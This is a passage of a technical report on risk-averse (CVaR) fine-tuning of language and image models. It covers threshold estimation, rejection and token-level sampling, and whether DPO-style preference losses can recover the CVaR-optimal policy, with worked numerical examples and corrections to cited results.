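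Liu and colleagues' results give some support for this explanation. When they used 1 set of extra parameters instead of 5, their model's score on Safe-RLHF at a test level of 0.2 dropped from 8.54 to 7.34. But increasing the number of sets from 5 to 16 raised the average score by only 0.39 percent, and 32 sets did slightly worse than 5. If capacity is the main cause, the effect of the training level should shrink as the model grows, provided that β and the data stay the same and training runs to convergence.

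α would also matter if training stopped before convergence. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so the log ratio is zero and G equals the reward r. The tail of G is then the tail of r, and early updates are risk-averse. In the five-response example with α = 0.2, the gradient of Liu and colleagues gives the responses weights of −25, −5, 0, 0 and 0, from worst to best. These weights penalize the two worst responses and do not distinguish among the other three. At α = 1 the weights are −5, −1, 0, 1 and 2, which favour the best response over the next best.

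Chaudhary and colleagues used short training runs. They trained GPT-2 on film reviews for 194 iterations, about one pass through the data, and GPT-J on only 70 percent of the training set before reaching a 24-hour limit. Their algorithm also uses the full batch for the first 30 iterations and then gradually shrinks the retained share, so it uses the chosen α only for about the last ten iterations. One could test this explanation by training much longer at a fixed β and checking whether models with different α converge.

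In RA-RLHF, however, a controller adjusts β to keep the measured KL divergence near a target of 6, and it measures the divergence only on the retained responses. Under a Gibbs policy for one prompt, low-reward responses have below-average log ratios, so this measurement would be too low. The controller would then reduce β and let the model move further from the reference. A smaller α would strengthen this effect and raise both reward and perplexity, which is the pattern Chaudhary and colleagues found. Across different prompts, the bias could go the other way, because hard prompts may require larger changes. Repeating the experiment with a fixed β, or with the divergence measured on the whole batch, would show how much this bias matters.

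Selecting the tail from a pooled batch also over-represents hard prompts, so a smaller α changes the mix of prompts the model trains on. A smaller α also leaves fewer examples per update, only 26 from a batch of 128 at α = 0.2. Sampling many responses to each prompt and selecting the tail within each prompt would remove the first effect, and keeping the number of retained responses constant would remove the second.

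Finally, the update may not follow the gradient of the stated objective. PPO normally treats G as a fixed reward, although G changes with the policy, so it omits part of the gradient. The omitted part averages to zero at α = 1 but not for smaller α, where the exact gradient of Liu and colleagues includes an extra weight of −β/α on every response in the tail. They suggest PPO as one way to implement their update, but a standard version would need this term added.

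Without the extra term in the gradient, training can stop at a policy that does not maximize the stated objective. With the threshold at the α-quantile of G, the expected update is zero for any policy whose lowest value of G has a probability of at least α. The Gibbs policy meets this condition. In the five-response example, so does the risk-averse policy that is optimal when the penalty is outside the tail average. Its lowest G, 0.81, has a probability of 0.83.

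RA-RLHF's update also differs from the CVaR gradient. The gradient formula that Chaudhary and colleagues quote from earlier work subtracts the tail threshold from each retained return, so no retained response gets a positive weight. Their PPO implementation instead standardizes the advantages, which measure how much better each token did than expected, to have mean zero. Some retained tokens then become more likely, even though they all come from the worst responses in the batch. Comparing the two updates on a problem with a handful of responses, where the exact optimum is known, would take little compute.

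When an objective applies CVaR to G separately for each prompt, all responses to a given prompt have the same G at the optimum. A developer can therefore check whether training has reached the optimum by sampling many responses to one prompt from the trained model and computing G for each, using the final β. If the values vary widely, the model is still far from the Gibbs policy, and limited capacity, unfinished training or a faulty update could explain why α matters. If the values are nearly equal but models trained at different α still behave differently, the training runs probably ended with different values of β.

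## Computing the threshold and sampling from the policy

To use the optimal policy, a developer needs to find η and sample responses from π_η. Both steps require only the reference policy and the reward model, because Z(η) is an average over responses from the reference policy.

### Estimating the threshold from one batch

For a given prompt, draw N responses from the reference policy and score them to get rewards r₁, …, r_N. Then replace the average in Z(η) with the average over this batch:

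F̂(η) = η + β log[ (1/N) Σ exp(−(η − rᵢ)₊/(αβ)) ].

We can use the same batch of N responses for every threshold η. F̂ is the exact threshold objective for a reference that produces each of these responses with probability 1/N. This reference has finitely many reward levels, so every peak of F̂ is at an observed reward. Evaluating F̂ at all the observed rewards therefore finds its global maximum, even if it has several peaks.

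The full check is cheap. Sort the rewards from lowest to highest, set A₁ = 1 and compute

A_{k+1} = 1 + A_k exp(−(r_{k+1} − r_k)/(αβ)).

The batch average at η = r_k is then (A_k + N − k)/N, so one pass through the sorted list gives F̂ at every observed reward. This pass takes far less time than generating and scoring the responses.

In the five-response example with α = 0.2 and β = 1, the threshold estimated from a batch of 100 is wrong about one time in seven, nearly always because it is 1 instead of 2. The resulting policy has a CVaR of 0.99, compared with 1.96 for the optimum, and an objective value of 0.65, compared with 0.81. With a batch of 1,000, the estimate is wrong about three times in 10,000.

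If F̂ is within ε of F at every threshold, the chosen η̂ satisfies F(η̂) ≥ F(η) − 2ε for every other η. Since F(η̂) is a lower bound on the objective value of π_η̂, that value is within 2ε of the optimum. This holds even if F has more than one peak.

Rare high scores can make the estimated threshold unstable. Suppose again that the reference produces, with probability 0.001, a worthless response that the reward model scores as 10. A batch of 1,000 misses this response 37 percent of the time, and the estimated threshold is then 2. If the batch contains it once or more, the threshold moves to 10 and the policy produces almost nothing but that response. Clipping the rewards at a level fixed in advance removes this dependence on whether the batch happens to contain the response.

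When the tail covers all prompts together, they share one threshold η, and the function to maximize is η plus β times the average of log Z(η) over prompts. Pooling all scores into a single Z(η) before taking the logarithm gives a value that is at least as high and usually higher. The pooled formula would apply if the policy could choose its prompts, so its value includes gains from avoiding hard ones.

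### Ternary search with a quadratic term

Liang and Yu also estimate the objective on a single batch, but they use ternary search. Each round evaluates the objective at two points that divide the current interval into thirds, then discards the outer third next to the worse point. This shrinks the interval by a third, so 35 rounds narrow it by a factor of more than a million.

With a single peak, this never discards the maximum by mistake. With several peaks it can, so Liang and Yu add a quadratic term. In the notation used here, they maximize

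F(η) − (κ/2)(η − η_c)²,

where η_c is a chosen centre. Because F never curves upwards faster than 1/(4α²β), any κ above that number makes the new function strictly concave, and ternary search is safe. The cost is a bias towards the centre. If η* maximizes F, the threshold that maximizes the new function has a value of F at most (κ/2)(η* − η_c)² below the maximum.

That bias can select the wrong peak. In the pass/fail example with α = 0.2 and β = 2, the best threshold is 1. Liang and Yu centre the quadratic at the reference's VaR in their experiments, which would be 0 here. Any κ above about 0.71 then moves the maximum to η = 0, and guaranteeing concavity requires κ above 3.125. Ternary search would then reliably return the reference policy, which fails 30 percent of the time, compared with 3.4 percent for the optimum. Checking both reward levels avoids the problem.

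By their Theorem 2, a batch size N that grows as 1/ε⁴, apart from a logarithmic factor, is enough to place the estimate within ε of the maximizer of the modified function. The fourth power arises because an objective is nearly flat at a smooth peak, so a threshold error of ε changes the value by only about ε². Locating the peak to within ε therefore requires values accurate to about ε², and the batch size grows with the inverse square of that accuracy. If a developer only wants a good objective value, N growing as 1/ε² is enough, by a lemma in their proof that does not require concavity.

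The constants in the bound are very large. For pure CVaR they include the factor exp((r_max − E_ref[r])/(αβ)), which is about 47,000 in the five-response example. With κ = 7.25, an accuracy of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, the theorem requires more than 10 trillion responses. The simulation above suggests that so many are not needed, so the bound is useful for its rate but not for choosing N.

In their synthetic experiment, Liang and Yu set κ = 0.02, although their general guarantee would require κ above 6.25. They estimated the threshold from 20,000 samples and found nearly the same value with a separate global search, so ternary search seems to have worked even without the guarantee. The bias is also negligible because κ is so small: at most about 0.006 in the objective if the true optimum is close to their estimate. They report that ternary search reaches a given accuracy with fewer evaluations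 than a uniform grid or gradient descent, but this matters little when the scores are already stored.

### How a threshold error changes the policy

Suppose the estimated threshold η̂ differs from the optimal threshold η by δ. The shortfall of any response then changes by at most δ, so its log weight changes by at most δ/(αβ). The logarithm of the normalizer changes by at most the same amount. Adding the two gives

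KL(π_η‖π_η̂) ≤ 2δ/(αβ).

This is the argument behind Theorem 6.2 of Wang and colleagues, but the theorem has the wrong constant for the lower tail. In their notation, the denominator should be αβ, but they print α(1 − β) for both tails. Their proof covers only the upper tail, where α(1 − β) is correct, and they call the other case symmetric. In this report's notation, the printed bound is 2δ/((1 − α)β), which is too small by a factor of four at α = 0.2.

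The printed bound can fail. In the five-response example with α = 0.1 and β = 1, the optimal threshold is still 2. Using 3 instead gives a divergence of 6.54, which exceeds the printed bound of 2.22 but not the corrected bound of 20. Spreading each reward over a very narrow interval, to satisfy the paper's assumption of a continuous distribution, barely changes these numbers.

For small errors the corrected bound is too pessimistic. Let d(y) be the drop in the log weight of response y when the threshold rises from η to η̂. Then

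KL(π_η‖π_η̂) = E_{π_η}[d] + log E_{π_η}[exp(−d)].

Every d(y) lies between 0 and δ/(αβ), so Hoeffding's lemma bounds the right-hand side by δ²/(8α²β²). The same bound holds if the threshold falls. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event, to δ/(4αβ). Liang and Yu obtain the same bound by a different calculation.

None of these bounds helps when two peaks of F are nearly equal, because δ can then be large. In the pass/fail example at β = 4, the optimal threshold is 1, but F(1) exceeds F(0) by only 0.037. A developer will choose 0 instead whenever more than 31.0 percent of the responses in a batch fail. With a true failure rate of 30 percent, this happens about 23 percent of the time for a batch of 1,000 and 1.4 percent of the time for a batch of 10,000. The mistake lowers the objective only slightly, but the resulting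 policy fails 30 percent of the time instead of 11 percent. To make this mistake less likely, the developer can compare the two highest peaks of F̂ and draw a larger batch if they are close.

### Rejection sampling

Once η is known, a developer can sample from π_η without training anything. Draw a response from the reference, score it, and accept it with probability

exp(−(η − r)₊/(αβ)).

If the response is rejected, the sampler draws another. Responses that reach the threshold are always accepted. The probability of drawing and accepting y is π_ref(y) times its weight. Dividing by the total acceptance rate Z(η) gives exactly π_η(y), so any error in the final distribution comes only from error in the threshold.

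Each accepted response takes 1/Z(η) draws on average. In the five-response example at α = 0.2, that is 3.3 draws, and only 2.7 percent of requests need more than ten.

Rejection sampling also works for the Gibbs policy, with acceptance probability exp((r − r_max)/β), but it requires knowing r_max, the highest reward that any response can earn. At β = 0.542, where the Gibbs policy has the same divergence from the reference as the CVaR optimum, each accepted sample takes 9.9 draws on average. If the developer doesn't know that r_max is 3 and uses 4 to be safe, the average rises to about 63. Setting r_max too low makes some acceptance probabilities exceed 1, so the method is no longer exact. The CVaR weights never exceed 1, whatever the highest reward is.

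The CVaR optimum needs fewer draws than the Gibbs policy because part of its density ratio is flat. To reproduce a policy exactly, rejection sampling from the reference needs on average at least as many draws as the policy's largest density ratio. That ratio is never below exp(KL), which is 3.16 at a divergence of 1.150. The CVaR optimum comes close to this minimum because almost all its probability is on responses with the same density ratio. The Gibbs policy needs at least 9.9 draws on average because its best response has a density ratio of 9.9.

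The average number of draws that rejection sampling needs per answer grows exponentially with the divergence. With a small KL weight, the optimal policy may keep fewer than one in a million of the reference's responses, so each answer would take over a million draws on average. For moderate divergences, the accepted responses could also be used to train a model that answers in one attempt.

### Sampling token by token

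Rejection sampling generates a whole response before rejecting it, even when the first part might already show that acceptance is unlikely. The token-level formula derived earlier avoids this. After a partial response s, it multiplies the reference's probability of each next token t by W(st)/W(s), where W(s) is the average weight over the reference's completions of s. W(s) is also the probability that rejection sampling would accept a completion of s drawn from the reference, so a token becomes more likely if choosing it raises the chance of acceptance.

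Suppose the first token in the five-response example is either a, which leads to the responses with rewards 1 and 3, or b, which leads to those with rewards −4, 0 and 2. The reference chooses a with probability 0.45. With η = 2, the acceptance probability is 0.117 after a and 0.455 after b, and Z(2) is 0.303. The optimal policy therefore chooses a with probability 0.45 × 0.117/0.303 ≈ 0.174. After a, it chooses the response with reward 3 with probability 0.95.

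The threshold must stay at 2 for the whole response. After a, the reference earns 1 with probability 8/9 and 3 with probability 1/9. If we solved the CVaR problem again at that point, the best threshold would be 1, so the policy would keep the reference's probabilities and usually give the response with reward 1. Solving again raises the overall probability of a reward below 2 from 0.9 percent to 15.5 percent and lowers the CVaR from 1.96 to 1.23. Methods that reapply a risk measure at each step therefore optimize a different objective.

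W(s) is an average over an enormous number of completions, so in practice a model has to predict it. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) leaves the language model unchanged and trains a separate prefix scorer to predict the final ordinary reward from a partial response. One version learns by least squares from responses that the reference generated. The same procedure can learn W(s) if the training target is the acceptance weight instead of the reward, because least squares recovers the conditional average. Small values of W(s) need special care because the sampler uses ratios, and a small absolute error in a small value can be a large relative error.

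The order of averaging and exponentiating matters. Mudgal and colleagues multiply each token's probability by the exponential of its expected reward, but the optimum for whole responses requires the expectation of the exponentiated reward. Their formula is exact for a different objective, which trades reward against divergence one token at a time. They call this objective more restrictive than the usual one.

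Applying their formula to the CVaR pseudo-reward can give a very different policy. In the two-token example, the average shortfall is larger after b, because b can lead to rewards of −4 and 0. The exponential of the average therefore favours a, which the policy would choose 93 percent of the time instead of 17 percent. But the policy can easily avoid the bad responses after b when it chooses the next token, and the expectation of the exponential accounts for this. The policy based on averages has an objective value of −0.17, compared with 0.81 for the optimum. The two methods differ less when all completions of a partial response have similar rewards.

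Liang and Yu analyse the correct average in their theory but use the exponential of the average shortfall in their main experiments, as a practical approximation. Their final guarantee therefore does not cover those runs. It would say little about them in any case. Over T steps, it bounds the total variation distance by

exp(R/(αβ)) √T ε_v/(2β) + δ/(4αβ),

where R is the range of rewards and ε_v is the error in the logarithm of W, multiplied by β. In their synthetic experiment R is 50 and αβ is 0.2, so the first factor is about 10¹⁰⁸.

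Mudgal and colleagues provide evidence that prefix scorers can steer a language model towards a higher mean reward. They used the small model PaLM 2-XXS with rewards for response length, for helpfulness and harmlessness, and for summary quality. In one variant, the language model proposes K blocks of several tokens, and the method keeps the block with the highest predicted reward before continuing. This variant reached the same reward as choosing the best of K complete responses, but needed a K up to ten times smaller. For CVaR, the sampler could instead sample a block with probability proportional to W.

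### Experiments with image models

Wang and colleagues tested the two-stage method, as did Liang and Yu. The method first finds the threshold, then fine-tunes or steers the model with the pseudo-reward. Both groups used the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5 for their large experiments.

Wang and colleagues estimated the threshold from 10,000 images and then fine-tuned the model for 1,600 steps. Fine-tuning for the mean took the same number of steps and gave nearly the same mean reward but a slightly worse lower tail. They also compared their two-stage method with Flow Density Control, an earlier method that fine-tunes in several rounds and resets the threshold to the current model's VaR after each one. With the same computing time, divided into two rounds of 800 steps, Flow Density Control reached a mean of 0.633 and a CVaR of −0.604, compared with 0.850 and −0.306 for their method. Finding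 the threshold in advance therefore saved a good deal of training. All three methods scored the same on agreement between image and prompt, within the reported errors.

Wang and colleagues describe this experiment inconsistently. They give the reward as 100 times the ImageReward score, the KL weight as 1, and the optimal threshold as about 0.70. With this scaling, the original model's mean reward is 27. F(0.70) cannot exceed 0.70, while F(27) is at least 27 + log P_ref(r ≥ 27), which is above 13 even if only one image in a million has a reward of 27 or more. A threshold of 0.70 therefore cannot be optimal for the scaled reward. It fits the unscaled score, for which a normal approximation gives an optimal threshold of about 0.8. If the fine-tuning combined this threshold with the scaled reward, it penalized only images with an ImageReward score below 0.007. The measured improvement in the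 tail would still be real, but the model would have been trained towards the wrong policy.

The two-dimensional example of Wang and colleagues, in which the reward is normally distributed, is easier to check. They drew 10,000 points and reweighted them to represent each optimal policy. The CVaR optimum had a mean of 2.00 and a CVaR of 1.23, and the Gibbs policy had a mean of 2.03 and a CVaR of 0.03. The two means should be equal at the same KL weight, so the difference between them is sampling error.

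Liang and Yu steered an unchanged model instead of fine-tuning it. At each denoising step, their sampler draws ten candidates from the original model and picks one at random, favouring those with a lower predicted cost. Their synthetic test used a heavy-tailed mixture of two Cauchy distributions and a cost that grew with the squared distance from a target point, up to a cap of 50. They generated 1,000 samples with each of ten random seeds. In the original model, 19.4 percent of samples exceeded a cost level chosen to mark its worst fifth. Steering for the mean reduced this to 1.95 percent, and steering for CVaR reduced it to zero. If the samples are independent, zero cases in 10,000 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.03 percent.

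Liang and Yu partly address the earlier objection that equal KL weights do not produce equal divergence by repeating the experiment at KL weights of 0.5, 1, 5 and 10. They plot the share of high-cost samples against the samples' average log-likelihood under the original model, and steering for CVaR gives the better trade-off. Log-likelihood is only a rough substitute for divergence, since a sampler that always produced the same typical point would score well.

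The image experiments used the prompt "cat" and two rewards, how well the image file compresses and a predicted aesthetic rating. The tail is again the worst fifth, and higher is better throughout.

| Reward and method | Mean | Tail mean |
|---|---|---|
| Compressibility, original model | −95.99 | −123.38 |
| Compressibility, steered for the mean | −73.03 | −89.67 |
| Compressibility, steered for CVaR | −67.14 | −78.41 |
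| Aesthetic rating, original model | 5.885 | 5.460 |
| Aesthetic rating, steered for the mean | 5.917 | 5.515 |
| Aesthetic rating, steered for CVaR | 5.929 | 5.534 |

The improvement in compressibility is large and also appeared with the prompts "dog" and "rabbit". For the aesthetic rating, steering for CVaR raised the tail mean by only 0.019 more than steering for the mean did, about three times the standard error of the difference. Steering on a single prompt fits the objective studied here, in which the tail consists of the worst responses to one prompt. Wang and colleagues report one threshold for their whole fine-tuning run, so their result is less direct evidence about the worst images for any particular prompt.

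## What pairwise preferences reveal about the optimal policy

The derivations so far treat the reward of each response as known. In RLHF, developers have to infer these rewards from people's comparisons of responses. When the objective is the mean reward, developers can skip the reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons. This direct method does not work for CVaR, but the comparisons often contain enough information to find the CVaR optimum indirectly.

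### The Bradley–Terry model and DPO

Inferring rewards from comparisons requires an assumption about how rewards affect choices. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers y to y′ with probability

p(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

A reward gap of 1 gives a preference probability of 0.73, and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. The gap equals the log-odds of the preference probability p, log(p/(1 − p)).

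Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, combined this model with the Gibbs formula. Taking logarithms of the Gibbs policy gives r(y) = β log(π_G(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z_G. The normalizer Z_G is a sum over all possible responses, so it is expensive to estimate. But it is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels from the difference:

p(y ≻ y′) = σ( β log(π_G(y)/π_ref(y)) − β log(π_G(y′)/π_ref(y′)) ).

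Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), fits a policy π to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, with β times the log density ratio in place of the reward. If people preferred y_w to y_l, that pair contributes the loss

−log σ( β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) ).

Training needs no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) repeats the derivation and describes the method as simpler to implement and more stable to train than RLHF.

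If people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the data cover every pair, the Gibbs policy minimizes the DPO loss. Adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt changes neither the preferences nor the Gibbs policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that among the reward functions that differ only by such constants, exactly one has the form β log(π/π_ref), which is the implied reward of the policy π.

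Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum even when people's preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. This holds if RLHF uses the reward function that best fits the model to the same data, and if such a best fit exists.

Rafailov and colleagues also tested DPO on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to supply the preferences. In 22 training runs covering several methods, DPO reached a higher mean reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO could use the classifier's scores directly. No policy can have a higher mean reward than a Gibbs policy at the same divergence, so DPO probably came closer to the Gibbs policies than PPO did.

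### Inverting the CVaR optimum

We can take logarithms of the CVaR optimum in the same way. Multiplying by αβ gives

αβ log(π_η(y)/π_ref(y)) = −(η − r(y))₊ − αβ log Z(η) = min(r(y), η) + constant.

The constant is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses. If both score below the threshold η, the difference equals their reward gap. If both score at or above η, the difference is zero. If only one scores below η, the difference is that response's shortfall from η.

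So someone who knows α, β and the reference policy can recover the reward from the trained policy, but only up to the threshold η. All responses that score η or more have the same implied reward. They make up most of what the model writes, and 99.1 percent of its output in the five-response example with α = 0.2 and β = 1.

The threshold in that example is 2. The table compares the true preferences with those we would infer from the CVaR optimum if we weighted the log density ratio by either β or αβ.

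| Pair of rewards | True preference for the better response | Gap in log density ratio | Inferred preference, weight β | Inferred preference, weight αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and −4 | 0.98 | 20 | >0.999 | 0.98 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.73 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.73 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.73 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.73 |
| 3 and 2 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.88 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.73 |

DPO with weight β would therefore move away from the CVaR optimum if training started there. For each pair, the average update widens the gap between the two responses if the inferred preference is weaker than the true one, and narrows the gap if the inferred preference is stronger. DPO would raise the probability of the response with reward 3 relative to the response with reward 2, and narrow the gap between the responses with rewards 2 and 1.

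Running DPO on the true preferences with weight αβ does not recover the CVaR optimum, even though the last column matches those preferences whenever neither response scores above the threshold. With αβ = 0.2, DPO produces the Gibbs policy with KL weight 0.2. Below the threshold, this policy's log density ratio rises with reward at the same rate as the CVaR optimum's, but it keeps rising above the threshold. The policy gives the best response about 97 percent of the probability, compared with 17 percent under the CVaR optimum. It is the policy π_η for η = 3, so its objective value is F(3) = 0.038, compared with 0.805 for the optimum.

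The lower weight gives the CVaR optimum only when the optimal threshold is the highest reward. In this example, that happens at β = 0.5, where DPO with weight 0.1 would find the optimum exactly.

### A limit on pairwise losses

DPO uses a logistic loss, and a different loss might produce the flat top. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of losses f(z), where z is β times the difference between the log density ratios of the preferred and the rejected response, and f must be decreasing at zero. Besides DPO, the family includes the hinge loss max(0, 1 − z), used in SLiC, and the squared loss (z − 1)², used in IPO. The paper also lists losses that no preference method had used, such as the exponential loss exp(−z).

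If a share p of people prefer y to y′, the average loss for the pair is p f(z) + (1 − p) f(−z). This is smallest at z = log(p/(1 − p)) for the logistic loss and at half that value for the exponential loss. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these values are consistent across pairs, so one policy can attain them all. The exponential loss therefore also gives a Gibbs policy, but with twice the KL weight. Under both losses, a pair's gap in log density ratio depends only on its preference probability.

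The CVaR optimum does not have this property. In the table above, people prefer 2 to 1 as often as they prefer 3 to 2, but the gaps are 5 and 0, so no single function of p can give both.

We can rule out a loss that uses a different function for each pair by keeping α, β and the rewards the same and changing the reference probabilities from 0.05, 0.25, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.05 to 0.05, 0.25, 0.64, 0.05 and 0.01.

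| η | F(η), original reference | F(η), new reference |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4 | −4 |
| 0 | −0.051 | −0.051 |
| 1 | 0.646 | 0.646 |
| 2 | 0.805 | −0.744 |
| 3 | 0.038 | −1.569 |

Only 6 percent of the new reference's responses score 2 or more, so concentrating on them would require too much divergence, and the optimal threshold falls from 2 to 1. This reduces the required gap between the responses with rewards 1 and 2 from 5 to 0, although people still prefer the response with reward 2 with probability 0.73.

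If a loss sets each pair's gap using only that pair's preference probability, its minimizer cannot be the CVaR optimum for both references. The proof also covers losses that use a different function for each pair, as long as the functions do not change with the reference.

Letting the functions depend on the reference is not enough either, because the correct gap for a pair also depends on how good the other responses are. Suppose that, under the original reference, the response with reward 0 improves to 1. Then F(1) rises to 0.949 and F(2) to only 0.811, so the optimal threshold again falls to 1. The gap between the responses that originally had rewards 1 and 2 disappears, although the reference and people's preference between these two responses have not changed.

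For the hinge and squared losses, the best values for separate pairs can conflict, and the minimizer is a compromise between them. The argument extends to this case because Tang and colleagues prove that the policy minimizing any loss in their family is the Gibbs policy for a reward function that minimizes the same loss. This reward function depends on the comparisons but not on the reference policy, so with a fixed set of comparisons, the same gaps minimize the loss under both references. The gaps at the CVaR optimum, however, differ between the two.

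Developers often sample the responses for comparison from the reference policy, so changing the reference also changes the comparisons. The new comparisons change the gaps under IPO. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they do not change DPO's gaps, because those equal the log-odds for every pair, however often each pair appears in the data.

### IPO and win rates

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO because log-odds grow without limit as a preference approaches certainty. IPO uses win rates instead. Let μ be the distribution that supplies the responses for comparison, and let p(y ≻ μ) be the probability that people prefer y to a random response from μ. If μ and the reference can produce the same responses, the loss has a unique minimizer, with

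log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)) = [p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ)] / τ,

where τ is the KL weight in their notation. The gap for a pair therefore depends on the other responses and on how often μ produces them. If μ is the reference policy, it depends on the reference as well. These are the dependencies that the CVaR optimum requires, so the two-reference proof does not rule out IPO.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a higher reward is more likely to beat every opponent, so its win rate is strictly higher. IPO therefore never gives the same density ratio to two responses with different rewards, whatever μ and τ are, so it cannot produce a flat top that includes more than one reward level.

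In the five-response example, with comparisons sampled from the original reference, the responses with rewards 1, 2 and 3 have win rates of 0.506, 0.701 and 0.848. At τ = 1, the gap between the responses with rewards 1 and 2 is 0.195. Under the new reference, this gap rises to 0.199, while the CVaR optimum's gap falls from 5 to 0.

The same paper defines a more general objective, ΨPO, which does include the CVaR optimum for a suitable choice of its parts. The quantity to maximize is the average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) minus τ times the KL divergence, where y is drawn from the policy, y′ is drawn from μ, and Ψ can be any non-decreasing function. Setting Ψ to the log-odds gives the same optimum as DPO under the Bradley–Terry model, and setting it to the identity function gives IPO.

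To obtain the CVaR optimum, let μ always produce one benchmark response, whose reward equals the optimal threshold η. Set τ = β and

Ψ(p) = min( log(p/(1 − p)), 0 ) / α.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that y is preferred to the benchmark, a response with reward exactly η, are r(y) − η. Ψ therefore equals −(η − r(y))₊/α, the pseudo-reward for which π_η is optimal. Such a benchmark always exists when rewards are discrete. In the five-response example, it is the response with reward 2.

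A response thus incurs a penalty if people prefer the benchmark to it more than half the time, but gets no credit for beating the benchmark. Choosing the benchmark is difficult because it requires knowing the reference policy and the rewards of all the responses.

### What preferences and the reference determine together

The data may still contain the necessary information despite the limit on pairwise losses. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a general test for this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Data are sufficient for a purpose if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also give the same answer for that purpose.

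Under the Bradley–Terry model, preferences over all pairs of responses to a prompt determine every reward difference, so two reward functions that fit the preferences can differ only by a constant. Adding a constant c to every reward raises the optimal threshold by c and leaves every shortfall unchanged, so the optimal policy does not change. The preferences and the reference policy together therefore determine the CVaR-optimal policy for each prompt.

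A developer can find it by estimating the rewards from the comparisons, computing the threshold on a batch of responses from the reference, and then sampling from π_η or training a model towards it. The final step could even use DPO with weight β, provided that the developer replaces people's choices with simulated ones. The simulated preference for y over y′ is

σ( [(η − r(y′))₊ − (η − r(y))₊] / α ).

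These are the Bradley–Terry preferences for the pseudo-reward, so DPO's minimizer is π_η. In the example, the simulated annotator prefers 2 over 1 with probability 0.993 and chooses between 3 and 2 at random. The loss still compares two responses at a time, but each label depends on all the data through η.

**Coverage.** If a chain of comparisons links two responses, the reward differences along the chain add up to the difference between them, so people don't have to compare every pair. But comparisons don't determine the relative reward of two responses that no chain links. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses, one of which never appears in the data. The comparisons fix the ratio between the probabilities of the other two, but infinitely many policies minimize the loss.

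For CVaR, one missing reward can also change the relative probabilities of the other responses. Suppose nobody has compared the best response in the five-response example with any other. A reward of 1 for that response would make the optimal threshold 1, a reward of 3 would make it 2, and a reward of 10 would make it 10. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so the threshold depends on the reward model's predictions for the rest.

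The logistic function fixes the scale of the reward, because a gap of one unit means that the higher-reward option is preferred with probability 0.73. Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024) point out in *RA-PbRL* that estimating the reward requires knowing the function that links reward gaps to preference probabilities.

Suppose that people are less consistent than the model assumes, so that they prefer y to y′ with probability σ(k(r(y) − r(y′))) for some k below 1. The fitted reward is then k times the true one. Multiplying every reward by k also multiplies the CVaR by k, so the developer maximizes

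k CVaR_α(π) − β KL(π‖π_ref) = k [ CVaR_α(π) − (β/k) KL(π‖π_ref) ].

Multiplying the reward by a wrong scale factor k therefore has the same effect as changing the KL weight from β to β/k while keeping the tail level α the same.

Rescaling the rewards also changes the Gibbs policy, but without a jump like the one the CVaR optimum makes at β ≈ 1.20 in the five-response example. If the fitted rewards are 20 percent too small, β = 1 has the effect of β = 1.25, which is past that jump. The CVaR optimum then gives a response with a reward of 2 or more 43 percent of the time instead of 99 percent. For the Gibbs policy, the drop is from 68 to 61 percent.

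Having few comparisons can also cause errors of scale. If people prefer one response with probability 0.8, three independent comparisons will all favour it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). When they do, the Bradley–Terry model fits best with an infinite reward gap.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on three responses, with one comparison for each pair. The comparisons were consistent with a single ranking, and DPO moved all the probability to the top response at every value of τ they tried. IPO stayed close to the reference policy when τ was large.

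The two-step method for CVaR has the same weakness. With a consistent ranking and no regularization, the fitted reward gaps grow without limit. This has the same effect as reducing β to zero, so the policy collapses onto the best response at every α. Regularizing the reward model keeps the gaps finite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that underfitted reward models may be why standard RLHF is less prone to this problem than DPO. For CVaR, the amount of regularization affects the threshold because it sets the scale of the rewards.

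### One tail for all prompts

Pairwise preferences determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. This constant does not affect the optimal policy only if each prompt has its own tail, as in the objective of Liu and colleagues. If one tail covers all prompts, they share a threshold, so the constants affect which prompts contribute to the tail.

Suppose two prompts are equally common and the reference fails on each 30 percent of the time. On prompt 1, a failure scores 0 and a pass scores 1. On prompt 2, a failure scores c and a pass scores c + 1. People's preferences within each prompt do not depend on c, because people compare only answers to the same prompt. The table shows the optimal policy for the pooled tail at α = 0.2 and β = 1.

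| c | Shared threshold | Failure rate on prompt 1 | Failure rate on prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −4 | 30% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.3% | 30% |

At c = 5, even a failure on prompt 2 scores above the threshold, so the optimal policy matches the reference on that prompt. At c = −5, the same is true of prompt 1. All three policies are optimal for the same within-prompt preferences and the same reference, so no amount of such preference data can determine which one the developer should want. The constants don't affect which policy is optimal under the mean objective, because they add the same amount to every policy's mean reward.

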